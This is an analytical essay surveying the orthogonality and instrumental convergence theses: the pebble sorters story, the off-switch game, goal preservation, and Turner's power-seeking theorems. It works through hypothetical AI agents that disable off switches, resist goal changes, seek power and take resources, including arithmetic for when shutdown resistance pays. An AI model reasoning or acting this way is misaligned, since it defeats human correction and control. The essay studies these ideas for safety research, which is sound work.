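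Chess is also a very narrow case. A programmer can find and edit the line of code that holds the chess program's goal, whereas a trained neural network may have no such line. The chess program represents only the game, so it can't evaluate whether chess is worth playing. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) points out that an adult playing a small child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game, or may stop playing to deal with something more important. An agent that can think this broadly might also reconsider its goal of making paperclips.

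### The pebble sorters

Yudkowsky wrote the story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) to weaken many people's certainty that a superintelligence would see how pointless paperclips are. In it, a species cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, though its members can't explain what makes a heap correct. They agreed early on about small heaps, such as 23 and 29. A leader called Biko once declared that 91 was correct, and people took centuries to become sure that he was wrong. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, showing the two factors of 1957.

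Yudkowsky never states the rule, but a heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles. Biko's heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13, and a heap of 1957 is incorrect because 1957 is 19 × 103.

The pebble sorters are now about to build AI. A few of them worry that it might prefer heaps of 8. The rest find this absurd, because they think any mind stupid enough to like heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be a threat. Their history seems to support their conclusion that "smarter minds equal smarter heaps", since they agreed on larger and larger heaps as their civilisation advanced, while their closest animal relatives manage only 2 or 3 pebbles.

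A human reader can see the pebble sorters' mistake. Intelligence helped them build correct heaps because they already wanted to. A machine that didn't want prime heaps could recognise every prime number and still have no reason to build one. Human moral progress may likewise come from people working out what they already care about. If so, we can learn little from it about minds that care about something else.

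One reader replied that a superintelligence would quickly spot the pattern, so if the pebble sorters programmed it to build "correct" heaps, it would build the right ones. That is true only if they had made it want what they meant by "correct". A more serious problem is that the story uses a value every reader already considers arbitrary. Someone who believes cruelty is wrong whatever anyone wants will say morality isn't like sorting pebbles, and the story gives them no reason to change their mind. It does show that even if smarter people have long tended to agree more, this is poor evidence about machines.

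### Two senses of "intelligence"

Plenty of people share the pebble sorters' confidence. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, four speakers argued that genuine intelligence rules out single-minded, catastrophic goals, partly because a system clever enough to destroy the world would also be able to reason about ethics.

Müller and Cannon use this thought to criticize the whole argument for AI risk. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first is true of general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one already has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't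 follow.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or even that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't suppose it could realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

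The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that considering a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing so. It can also consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the answer is no. If "bad" means what humans mean by it, the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad in that sense and still have no reason to care.

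Häggström applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge the switch by the number of paperclips that would result, so it would normally refuse. In one exception he describes, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then switch. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent might often gain from rewriting its goals in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. If so, an agent's goals could depend on its intelligence and its rivals, but this would not push it towards morality in particular.

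Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal. Humans may not have one. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that people do have fixed final goals, namely basic drives such as those for food and oxygen. This isn't very convincing, since some people starve themselves for a cause. He makes a better suggestion that, because humans and AI systems are very different, the fact that people rethink their goals doesn't show that a machine must rethink its own.

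Müller and Cannon are right that a definition can't settle the question. Defining intelligence as instrumental skill makes the thesis easy to defend, but leaves open whether a machine could be powerful enough to be dangerous without also rethinking its goals. A broader definition can't make anyone safer either. As Yudkowsky points out, a machine that can surround a star with solar collectors has the same power whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

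### Would it discover that paperclips are worthless?

Some philosophers think there are moral facts that anyone clever enough could discover. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses this idea to argue that a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. If it were rational, it would then change its goal. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%.

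Häggström shows that this argument works only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker version,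 in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational.

Dung's main point is that even the strongest internalism doesn't help. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no desire to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

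Bostrom also argues that a machine could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral facts. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are motivating in themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of goals against intelligence. This objection seems fair if the graph is meant to include minds that surpass humans at everything, since that would include ethics. It is weaker against a machine that is good enough at engineering and strategy to take control but has no great insight into ethics.

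A moral superintelligence might not be safe either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a machine that discovers that it is morally right to create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the machine might take them apart and use the matter to produce it more efficiently.

### Do goals and intelligence separate so cleanly?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, accepts the weak thesis but rejects the strong one. She thinks something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible, so she rejects "diagonality", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. But she also doubts that minds generally divide into one part that holds the goals and another that gets cleverer. She thinks the relation between intelligence and goals is oblique, somewhere between independence (a right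 angle) and convergence (a single line), and probably closer to convergence.

An agent's goals depend on its concepts. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs. Concepts also change as an agent learns. Someone who discovers that a house has more rooms than they thought, connected differently, has to work out how their old map of it corresponds to the new one. Taylor thinks something similar happened when physicists moved from Newtonian physics to relativity, and she doubts that rationality alone can determine the right way to translate an old goal into new concepts. A paperclip maximiser that learned radically new physics might have to decide again what counts as a paperclip.

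The physicist Max Tegmark had raised a similar worry. Häggström (2018) examined it in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* as one of four weak points, along with goals that refer to themselves, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they called for some humility about predictions.

In the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier copy of Yudkowsky's article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. Yudkowsky had suggested that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% was too high even for half that efficiency. He imagined an agent made of many internal processes, some of which tend to spread for their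 own sake. An agent with a fixed goal might have to spend effort suppressing them, while an agent that only wanted to expand its influence could let them grow.

A small handicap might not matter much. Christiano considered two projects racing to take over the world, whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two. A 5% disadvantage would cut one project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. The failure of the strong thesis also wouldn't necessarily be good news. Christiano thought that if orthogonality failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, and Taylor thinks human values in their present form can't survive in a superintelligence.

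*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a more hopeful reason to doubt that intelligence and values are separate. Evolved creatures learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence is tied to their values from the start. This describes animals well, but engineers can choose what to reward. Dung points out that they can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, provided the rewards aren't too rare, and that game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because it earned them points. He leaves open whether such freely chosen rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, so the strong thesis remains plausible but unproven.

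### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if nearly every AI system that people build has one of a few kinds of goal, just as parents can give a child almost any name, but nobody expects children's names to be random. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines an agent whose goal changes as it reflects, and asks which goals it could finally settle on. It could settle on almost any goal if orthogonality holds, but on only one if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. There might also be a moderate number of possible final goals, in which case designers would have to start the machine close enough to a good one.

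In 2013, Armstrong thought the thesis was "mainly limited to a warning" for real designers that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, because they use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses the thesis modestly, as one premise among several in the argument for catastrophe.

Today's language models start by learning to predict huge amounts of human writing, and further training then adjusts their behaviour. Because people often write about human aims and hardly ever about wanting only paperclips, whatever goals these models have probably start out closer to human ones than goals chosen at random from all possible goals would be. In 2008, a reader of the pebble story similarly predicted that people who built an AI that could really communicate with them would give it a morality like their own "without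 even trying". That may be too optimistic, because human writing also includes fanatics and swindlers, and a model can learn to describe a value without holding it. Still, training on human text is a good reason to think that paperclip-like goals are less likely than the thought experiment might suggest. They remain possible, since a developer could train the same model further by rewarding it only for making paperclips.

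## Why would agents with different goals take the same steps?

Training on human writing may make paperclip-like goals unlikely, but an AI system with a more ordinary goal could still resist shutdown or take resources that people need. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same few steps help with nearly every goal. If so, people can predict those steps without knowing a system's goal.

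In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with different goals would tend to take some of the same steps. Bostrom named this thesis four years later. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot that only plays chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". By "drive" he meant a tendency, not a feeling. *Instrumental succession* notes that some readers still object to the word because it suggests human motives, and that Bostrom restated the drives in more neutral terms for a similar reason.

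*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a comparison to chess to explain how observers can predict something about a machine much cleverer than they are. A weak player can be very confident that a strong program will win without being able to predict its next move.

The argument also assumes that an agent's preferences are fairly consistent. Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person pays $10 for each move to a preferred city, three moves cost $30 and bring them back to where they started. He expected a self-improving AI to look for such faults in itself and remove them. That is plausible for faults that cause large losses, but a system has little reason to fix inconsistencies that cause only small ones.

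### Staying in operation

Stuart Russell argues that an AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programs it to protect itself, contrary to what some people have claimed. His example is a robot that only has to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so anything that stopped the robot would also keep it from achieving its goal.

Simple arithmetic shows why the particular goal hardly matters. An agent expects to produce *V* units of whatever it values if it is left running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it produces any. It can remove that chance, perhaps by disabling the switch, but doing so reduces its output by a fraction *c*.

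- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.9*V*.
- If it disables the switch, it gets (1 − *c*)*V*.

Disabling the switch is better whenever *c* is below 0.1. If a machine could make 1,000,000 paperclips and disabling the switch reduces output by 5%, it makes 950,000, compared with an expected 900,000 if it leaves the switch alone. *V* cancels out, so the result is the same for cups of coffee, games of chess or lives saved.

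The calculation assumes that disabling the switch always works. If tampering with it has a 20% chance of provoking people to shut the agent down by other means, the agent expects at most 0.8*V* and should leave the switch alone. Maximizing expected value may therefore lead an agent to leave the switch alone when watchful people could still shut it down, but to disable the switch when it is too powerful for them to stop.

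An agent's survival is also useful only if the agent is good at achieving its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* assumes that an advanced AI will "probably be the best entity to achieve its goals". If a newer machine with the same goal could make 1,200,000 paperclips in the same factory, the older one should let itself be replaced. Copies could also pursue the goal if the original were destroyed. But according to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system with many copies would usually still protect itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

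*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies another gap in the argument. An agent may have several final goals, and survival can help with one without helping with the whole set. For example, an office assistant might want both to finish a report and to obey its manager. If the manager tells it to shut down, staying on would help with the report but would be disobedient. Whether the assistant resists depends on how much it cares about each goal, so showing that survival helps with the report isn't enough to show that it will resist.

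### One cup of coffee in five minutes

A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully meet with limited effort, time or resources. Russell's robot might have to deliver one cup of coffee within five minutes, with a 0.01% chance that someone will switch it off in that time. If nothing else can go wrong, it has a 99.99% chance of success when it ignores the switch, and disabling the switch can add at most 0.01 percentage points. If disabling the switch had even a 1% chance of making the coffee late, the robot would do better to ignore it.

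The incentive is so small mainly because the task is short. At the same rate of risk, a robot that had to keep working would face a 10% chance of shutdown within about 88 hours. If the goal has no end date, even a tiny rate of risk eventually adds up to a large chance of shutdown.

A bounded goal doesn't remove the incentive completely. If disabling the switch has no downside, the robot still gains very slightly by doing it, much as Bostrom's machine might keep checking that it really had made 32 paperclips. The figure of 0.01% is also an average over many trips to the kitchen. The owner most needs the switch to work in an emergency, such as when the robot is about to run over the cat. When the owner then reaches for the switch, the chance of shutdown is close to 100%, and disabling the switch is worth almost as much to the robot as the coffee itself.

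### A robot that lets people switch it off

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a kind of robot that would let people switch it off.

The robot in the game wants whatever is best for a particular person, but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan that it thinks is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can carry out the plan at once, tell her about it and wait, or switch itself off. She knows whether the plan is good and will stop it if it isn't.

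| Robot's choice | Plan is good (60%) | Plan is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 4 more than acting at once, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never loses by asking a perfectly rational person, and gains whenever it thinks the plan could be good or bad. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9.

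This result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's goal is to benefit the person, and it has no other goal.
- It is uncertain about what would benefit her, and treats her decision as evidence.
- She judges the plan correctly.
- Asking costs nothing, and the robot doesn't deceive her about the plan.

The robot gains by waiting only if her decision is evidence about whether the plan is good. If the switch were pressed at random half the time, the robot would do better to act, because waiting would be worth only 1 on average instead of 2.

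The person's judgement also has to be good enough. If she judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4. This is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.6, which is the robot's own chance of being right if it goes ahead. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explains the danger that a robot will have less reason to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows that they are irrational.

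A paperclip maximiser doesn't meet the first assumption. It may know that its owner wants to switch it off, but the owner's wish isn't evidence about how to get more paperclips. The off-switch game therefore doesn't refute Russell's coffee argument for robots with a fixed goal of their own, but it does give designers a reason to build a different kind of robot.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

A well-known thought experiment about Mahatma Gandhi illustrates why an agent would try to keep its goals. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Once he had taken it, he would be quite content to kill. But he refuses it because, when he makes the choice, he still wants nobody to be killed and can foresee that the pill would probably lead to deaths.

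The paperclip maximiser resists a change of goal for the same reason. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses an extreme case in which the new goal would be to minimise the number of paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues more generally that an agent fixated on its present goal would never choose to change it if the agent were intelligent enough to foresee the effect.

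Gandhi is an imperfect example, because he would also refuse the pill on the grounds that murder is wrong, and the thesis is supposed to apply to agents with no moral beliefs. Many people are also less protective of their values than he is. They expect parenthood or old age to change what they care about, and do nothing to prevent it.

Omohundro listed three exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. An agent might have a goal about its own stored goal, which it could achieve by rewriting what is stored. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expected to use. An agent might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and show this desire to its rivals to deter them. He considered these cases odd, though the third resembles the bargaining that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think might often lead an agent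 to rewrite its goals.

How designers define the goal also matters. A chess robot might count its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and edit the register. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats goal-keeping as a design problem and looks for goals that would lead an agent to accept updates. It studies the condition that a possible interruption through an approved channel should never change which actions are best for the agent. Another condition is that any agents the original agent has reason to create should accept updates too, since it could otherwise pass its goal on to a helper that people couldn't correct. Designers also have to avoid the opposite problem, an agent that tries to get its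 goal changed.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. It distinguishes means-rationality, finding suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. The paper argues that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal by the time it stops pursuing it.

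Marian, for example, wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she still wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants one. According to this argument, she never neglects the means to a goal she has at the time.

In the comments on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan's LessWrong post about the paper, a critic who used this example replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep that goal to get one. The paper anticipates this objection, accepting that agents normally shouldn't deprive themselves of means they will need. But it makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will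 no longer have the goal when it fails. The critic answered that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent ever fails at a goal it still has.

Other commenters thought the dispute depended on which goal an agent uses to judge its future. Suppose a machine will make 10 paperclips today and can either keep its goal and make 10 more tomorrow, or switch to baking and make 10 cakes tomorrow. If it judges both days by today's goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by that day's goal, both options score 20, so it has no reason to keep its goal. But one commenter pointed out that an agent that judges each day this way would want to adopt a very easy goal immediately, so it would be a strange machine to build.

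Another commenter objected that a goal an agent is happy to lose is hardly a goal. If employees tell their boss that their goal is to finish a report they have no desire to finish, they are more or less lying. Southan prefers to define a final goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligence might not care about things the way humans do.

Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving it up. He also finds it plausible that people will build AI systems that protect their values, since humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. But he sees this as a claim about AI systems that resemble those we know, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted one that covers even a completely alien superintelligence.

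The critics seem to be right about agents as this literature defines them. An agent that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal will judge giving up the goal in the same way, and will normally reject it. But the paper does show that this rejection follows from how such agents judge the future, and that rationality alone does not guarantee it.

### Improving itself and gaining resources

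The case for self-improvement is similar to the case for survival. If an agent spends the first tenth of its working life on an improvement that makes it 20% more productive for the rest, its total output rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), whether it plays chess or makes paperclips. The robot with five minutes to fetch a coffee would gain nothing, because its task would end before the improvement made up for the time it took.

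Self-improvement is also risky for the agent, because a mistake could permanently change its goal. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing themselves. He doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by restricting access to a system's code, since a capable system would try to get around the restriction. Even a system designed with a revulsion against changing itself might build a separate agent to do what it could not.

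Resources are useful for almost any goal. Even the chess robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Better technology, another item on Bostrom's list, lets an agent get more out of the resources it has. Later writers added what *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls optionality, meaning a position from which an agent can still achieve many goals. For example, an agent can save money before it knows what it will need.

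Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that extra resources can never hurt an agent, since it can leave them unused, so it will take them when doing so has no net downside, unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. They also prove theorems to this effect for a simple mathematical model. In practice, taking resources often has downsides, such as the time spent guarding them or the enemies made.

The same reasoning can also support peaceful behaviour. Waser argues that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their model agent would trade, but only while it gained more from trade than from force. This cooperation protects people only as long as they have something to bargain with.

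Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the thesis is too vaguely defined to have made meaningful predictions about the real world. This is a reasonable criticism of Bostrom's wording, since he claimed that certain instrumental goals help with "a wide range" of final goals and situations without saying how wide. It is less damaging to an argument with stated conditions, such as the off-switch arithmetic, which gives a definite answer for any given risk and cost. Someone still has to find out whether a real AI system weighs its options that way.

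### Would a paperclip world be barren?

Arun, a computer scientist, suggests that a world devoted to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich", whereas the usual story ends with a universe full of paperclips and nothing worth having. Such a world would need enormous amounts of steel and energy, missions to other planets, and science and engineering on a vast scale. Perhaps it would also need play and art, to keep its machines creative. Humans might be gone, which Arun agrees would be a catastrophe for them. But he compares paperclip production to evolution, which in effect rewarded only replication and still led to friendship and music.

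Arun thinks what happens next depends on whether a central authority enforces the goal. Without one, some machines would put slightly more effort into copying themselves and slightly less into making paperclips, and these would spread. If two types started in equal numbers and one multiplied just 1% faster per generation, it would outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 generations. Paperclip-making might survive for a while as a useless habit. With a central authority, the machines might work together like the cells of a body, but some would still go rogue, as cancer cells do, and a few might take too much effort to hunt down.

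Arun's version tests two assumptions in the original story. One is that a pointless final goal must produce a pointless world. It need not, because most of what an agent does may be instrumental, and a difficult goal can require much knowledge and cooperation. But a paperclip maximiser would value science and play only as ways to get more paperclips. Once it had found the best way to make them, or had nearly run out of iron, it would have reason to dismantle its scientists and artists too. A central paperclip planner could decide to abolish music, which evolution can't do because it has no plan.

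The other assumption is that the goal will last. The argument from Gandhi's pill is about a single agent deciding whether to change its own goal. In a population of machines that copy themselves, the shared goal can drift even if no machine chooses to change its own, because small copying errors build up and selection favours machines that spread. A paperclip maximiser that foresaw this would have reason to make few copies, or to check them carefully.

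## Does the argument hold when it is worked out in a small model?

The instrumental convergence thesis leaves open how many goals favour the same steps. In a model small enough to check by hand, we can count the goals that favour staying in operation and see what the count depends on.

### A choice with four outcomes

An agent can stop or keep going. If it stops, the only possible outcome is "off". If it keeps going, it can choose one of three other outcomes, A, B and C. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1. The agent takes whichever action leads to the outcome it values most.

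Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value. Being off is the best outcome for one agent in four, and the other three stay on, although none of them values survival for its own sake. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, 99 agents in 100 would stay on.

The agents keep going because they can choose among A, B and C. If chance picked one of the three for them, they would compare off with the average value of the three, and only half would keep going. If they can choose, but keeping going takes effort worth 0.25 on the same scale, the share also falls to about half. But if an agent that keeps going can still switch itself off later without penalty, the agents that like off best lose nothing by waiting. If those agents toss a coin to decide whether to wait, seven in eight of all the agents keep going at first.

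Suppose we describe "off" in more detail. The machine could be off in a warehouse, off with its memory saved, or off and sold for parts. If we give each of these its own random value and let the agent choose among them, there are three outcomes with the machine on and three with it off, so only half of the agents keep going. We have only made the list of outcomes longer, and the machine and its switch are the same.

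A count of goals therefore depends on how we divide the world into outcomes, and there is no neutral way to do that. The sensible rule is to separate outcomes only where the difference matters to the agent. An agent that cares only about proving theorems probably doesn't mind which warehouse it ends up in, so all the ways of being off are one outcome for that agent. But the same rule makes A, B and C one outcome if they differ only in the colour of the machine's paint, and then the share is still half.

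The count also assumes that every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely. Suppose instead that training makes 90% of agents rank stopping first and leaves the other 10% with random values. Three-quarters of that 10% keep going, which is 7.5% of all agents. Three-quarters of the possible rankings still favour keeping going, but few agents now have those rankings. If training instead made 90% of agents rank A first, perhaps because A is a finished task, 97.5% would keep going.

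Even 7.5% may be too high. If ten developers each trained one such agent independently, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would keep going.

### What "most goals" means in the theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent is in one of a finite number of states and each action moves it to another state with fixed probabilities. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

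They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of goals, of how well an agent could do from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for starting in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

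In the four-outcome model, if each outcome lasts forever once the agent reaches it, off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The position with A, B and C still open has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

The claim that most goals favour gaining power is not true by definition. A state's power is an average over goals, so a few goals that do extremely well from that state can make its power high. "Most" counts every goal equally, however large the gain. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

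Their proof therefore requires a symmetry in which the futures available after one action, once some states have swapped labels, include all the futures available after the other. In the four-outcome model, swapping "off" with "A" turns the only future on the stopping side into one of the three on the other side. Every goal that ranks off first can therefore be matched with one that ranks A first by exchanging the values of off and A, so goals that favour stopping cannot outnumber the rest. The proof also requires that the agent have no other route to either set of futures.

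"Most goals" then refers to an exact count of the ways to rearrange a goal's values among the outcomes. For example, a goal might value off at 10 and A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes. Off gets the 10 in six of them, and the other 18 favour continuing. By the theorem, for any starting goal, at least as many rearrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side. Each rearrangement counts once, whether or not anyone would build an agent with that goal.

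Turner and colleagues also proved that when an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, most goals make it best not to end up in any given state. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, because death leads to one final screen and survival leaves thousands of other endings open. Most of those reward functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

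As in the four-outcome model, the result changes when "off" is redescribed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the four-outcome model had a nine-state Dreamland in place of off, nine in twelve agents would choose it. If defenders of the theorem accept this, designers can easily fix the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. If they answer that a clever agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states is no longer enough to show that agents avoid shutdown.

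The best reply is to accept the second option and narrow the claim. An agent that wants something in the outside world, such as paperclips, gets nothing from any of the dream states, however many there are. It has a reason to stay out of Dreamland and avoid shutdown. But that reason comes from the kind of goal it has, so the claim is no longer about most goals.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's goals shows how it could have turned out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, many more rearrangements favour crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a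 good reward function, but thought that one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking might be hard to find.

### Turner's second thoughts

Alexander Turner, the lead author, at first drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that they suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That is a forecast of how an agent would behave, whereas the theorems are only about counts of goals. Turner also put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course.

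Turner now thinks it was misguided to focus on optimal policies at all, and that he made "a serious error" when he ignored a critic who told him so. He also thinks the original paper wrongly treats reward as the thing a trained system tries to get. In training, reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, but the system may never come to want reward or find the policy that earns the most. We may therefore learn little about a system trained with a reward function from a proof about the best policy for that function. Turner still finds the theorems interesting when applied to systems that have their own goals and plan how to achieve them. By September 2024 he was less gloomy about the technical problem of aligning AI.

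The sequel, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, addresses part of this criticism by dropping the assumptions that the agent is optimal and that it can see its whole environment. It assumes only that the agent's decision process is retargetable, which means roughly that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose that the agents in the four-outcome model follow their goal only 70% of the time and otherwise toss a coin. On average, 67.5% keep going (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50%), so the random choices weaken the tendency but don't remove it. However, the result is still based on counting possible settings and doesn't show which ones training will produce.

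### Taking what it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a single agent with a fixed goal rather than counting goals. They work out when the agent will take resources from a part of the universe it doesn't care about.

The model divides the universe into separate regions. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of it gets the same score. The agent can use resources from one region in another, and more resources let it do more.

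They call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources it uses and produces some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and it doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere, at least one of the agent's best plans includes taking resources from that region. If the extra resources would also let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes taking them.

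A little concern for the region doesn't protect it. Suppose the extra resources are worth 100 points to the agent elsewhere, and the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth 60. The agent still takes the resources. If the difference were worth 150, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent takes them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, permanently destroying it to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but only in certain regions. If there are four digits in a region it doesn't care about and four 0s in one it does, it burns the four digits and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. If it cared about the first region too, it would still burn nearly all the digits there or turn them into 1s.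 Either way, anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it.

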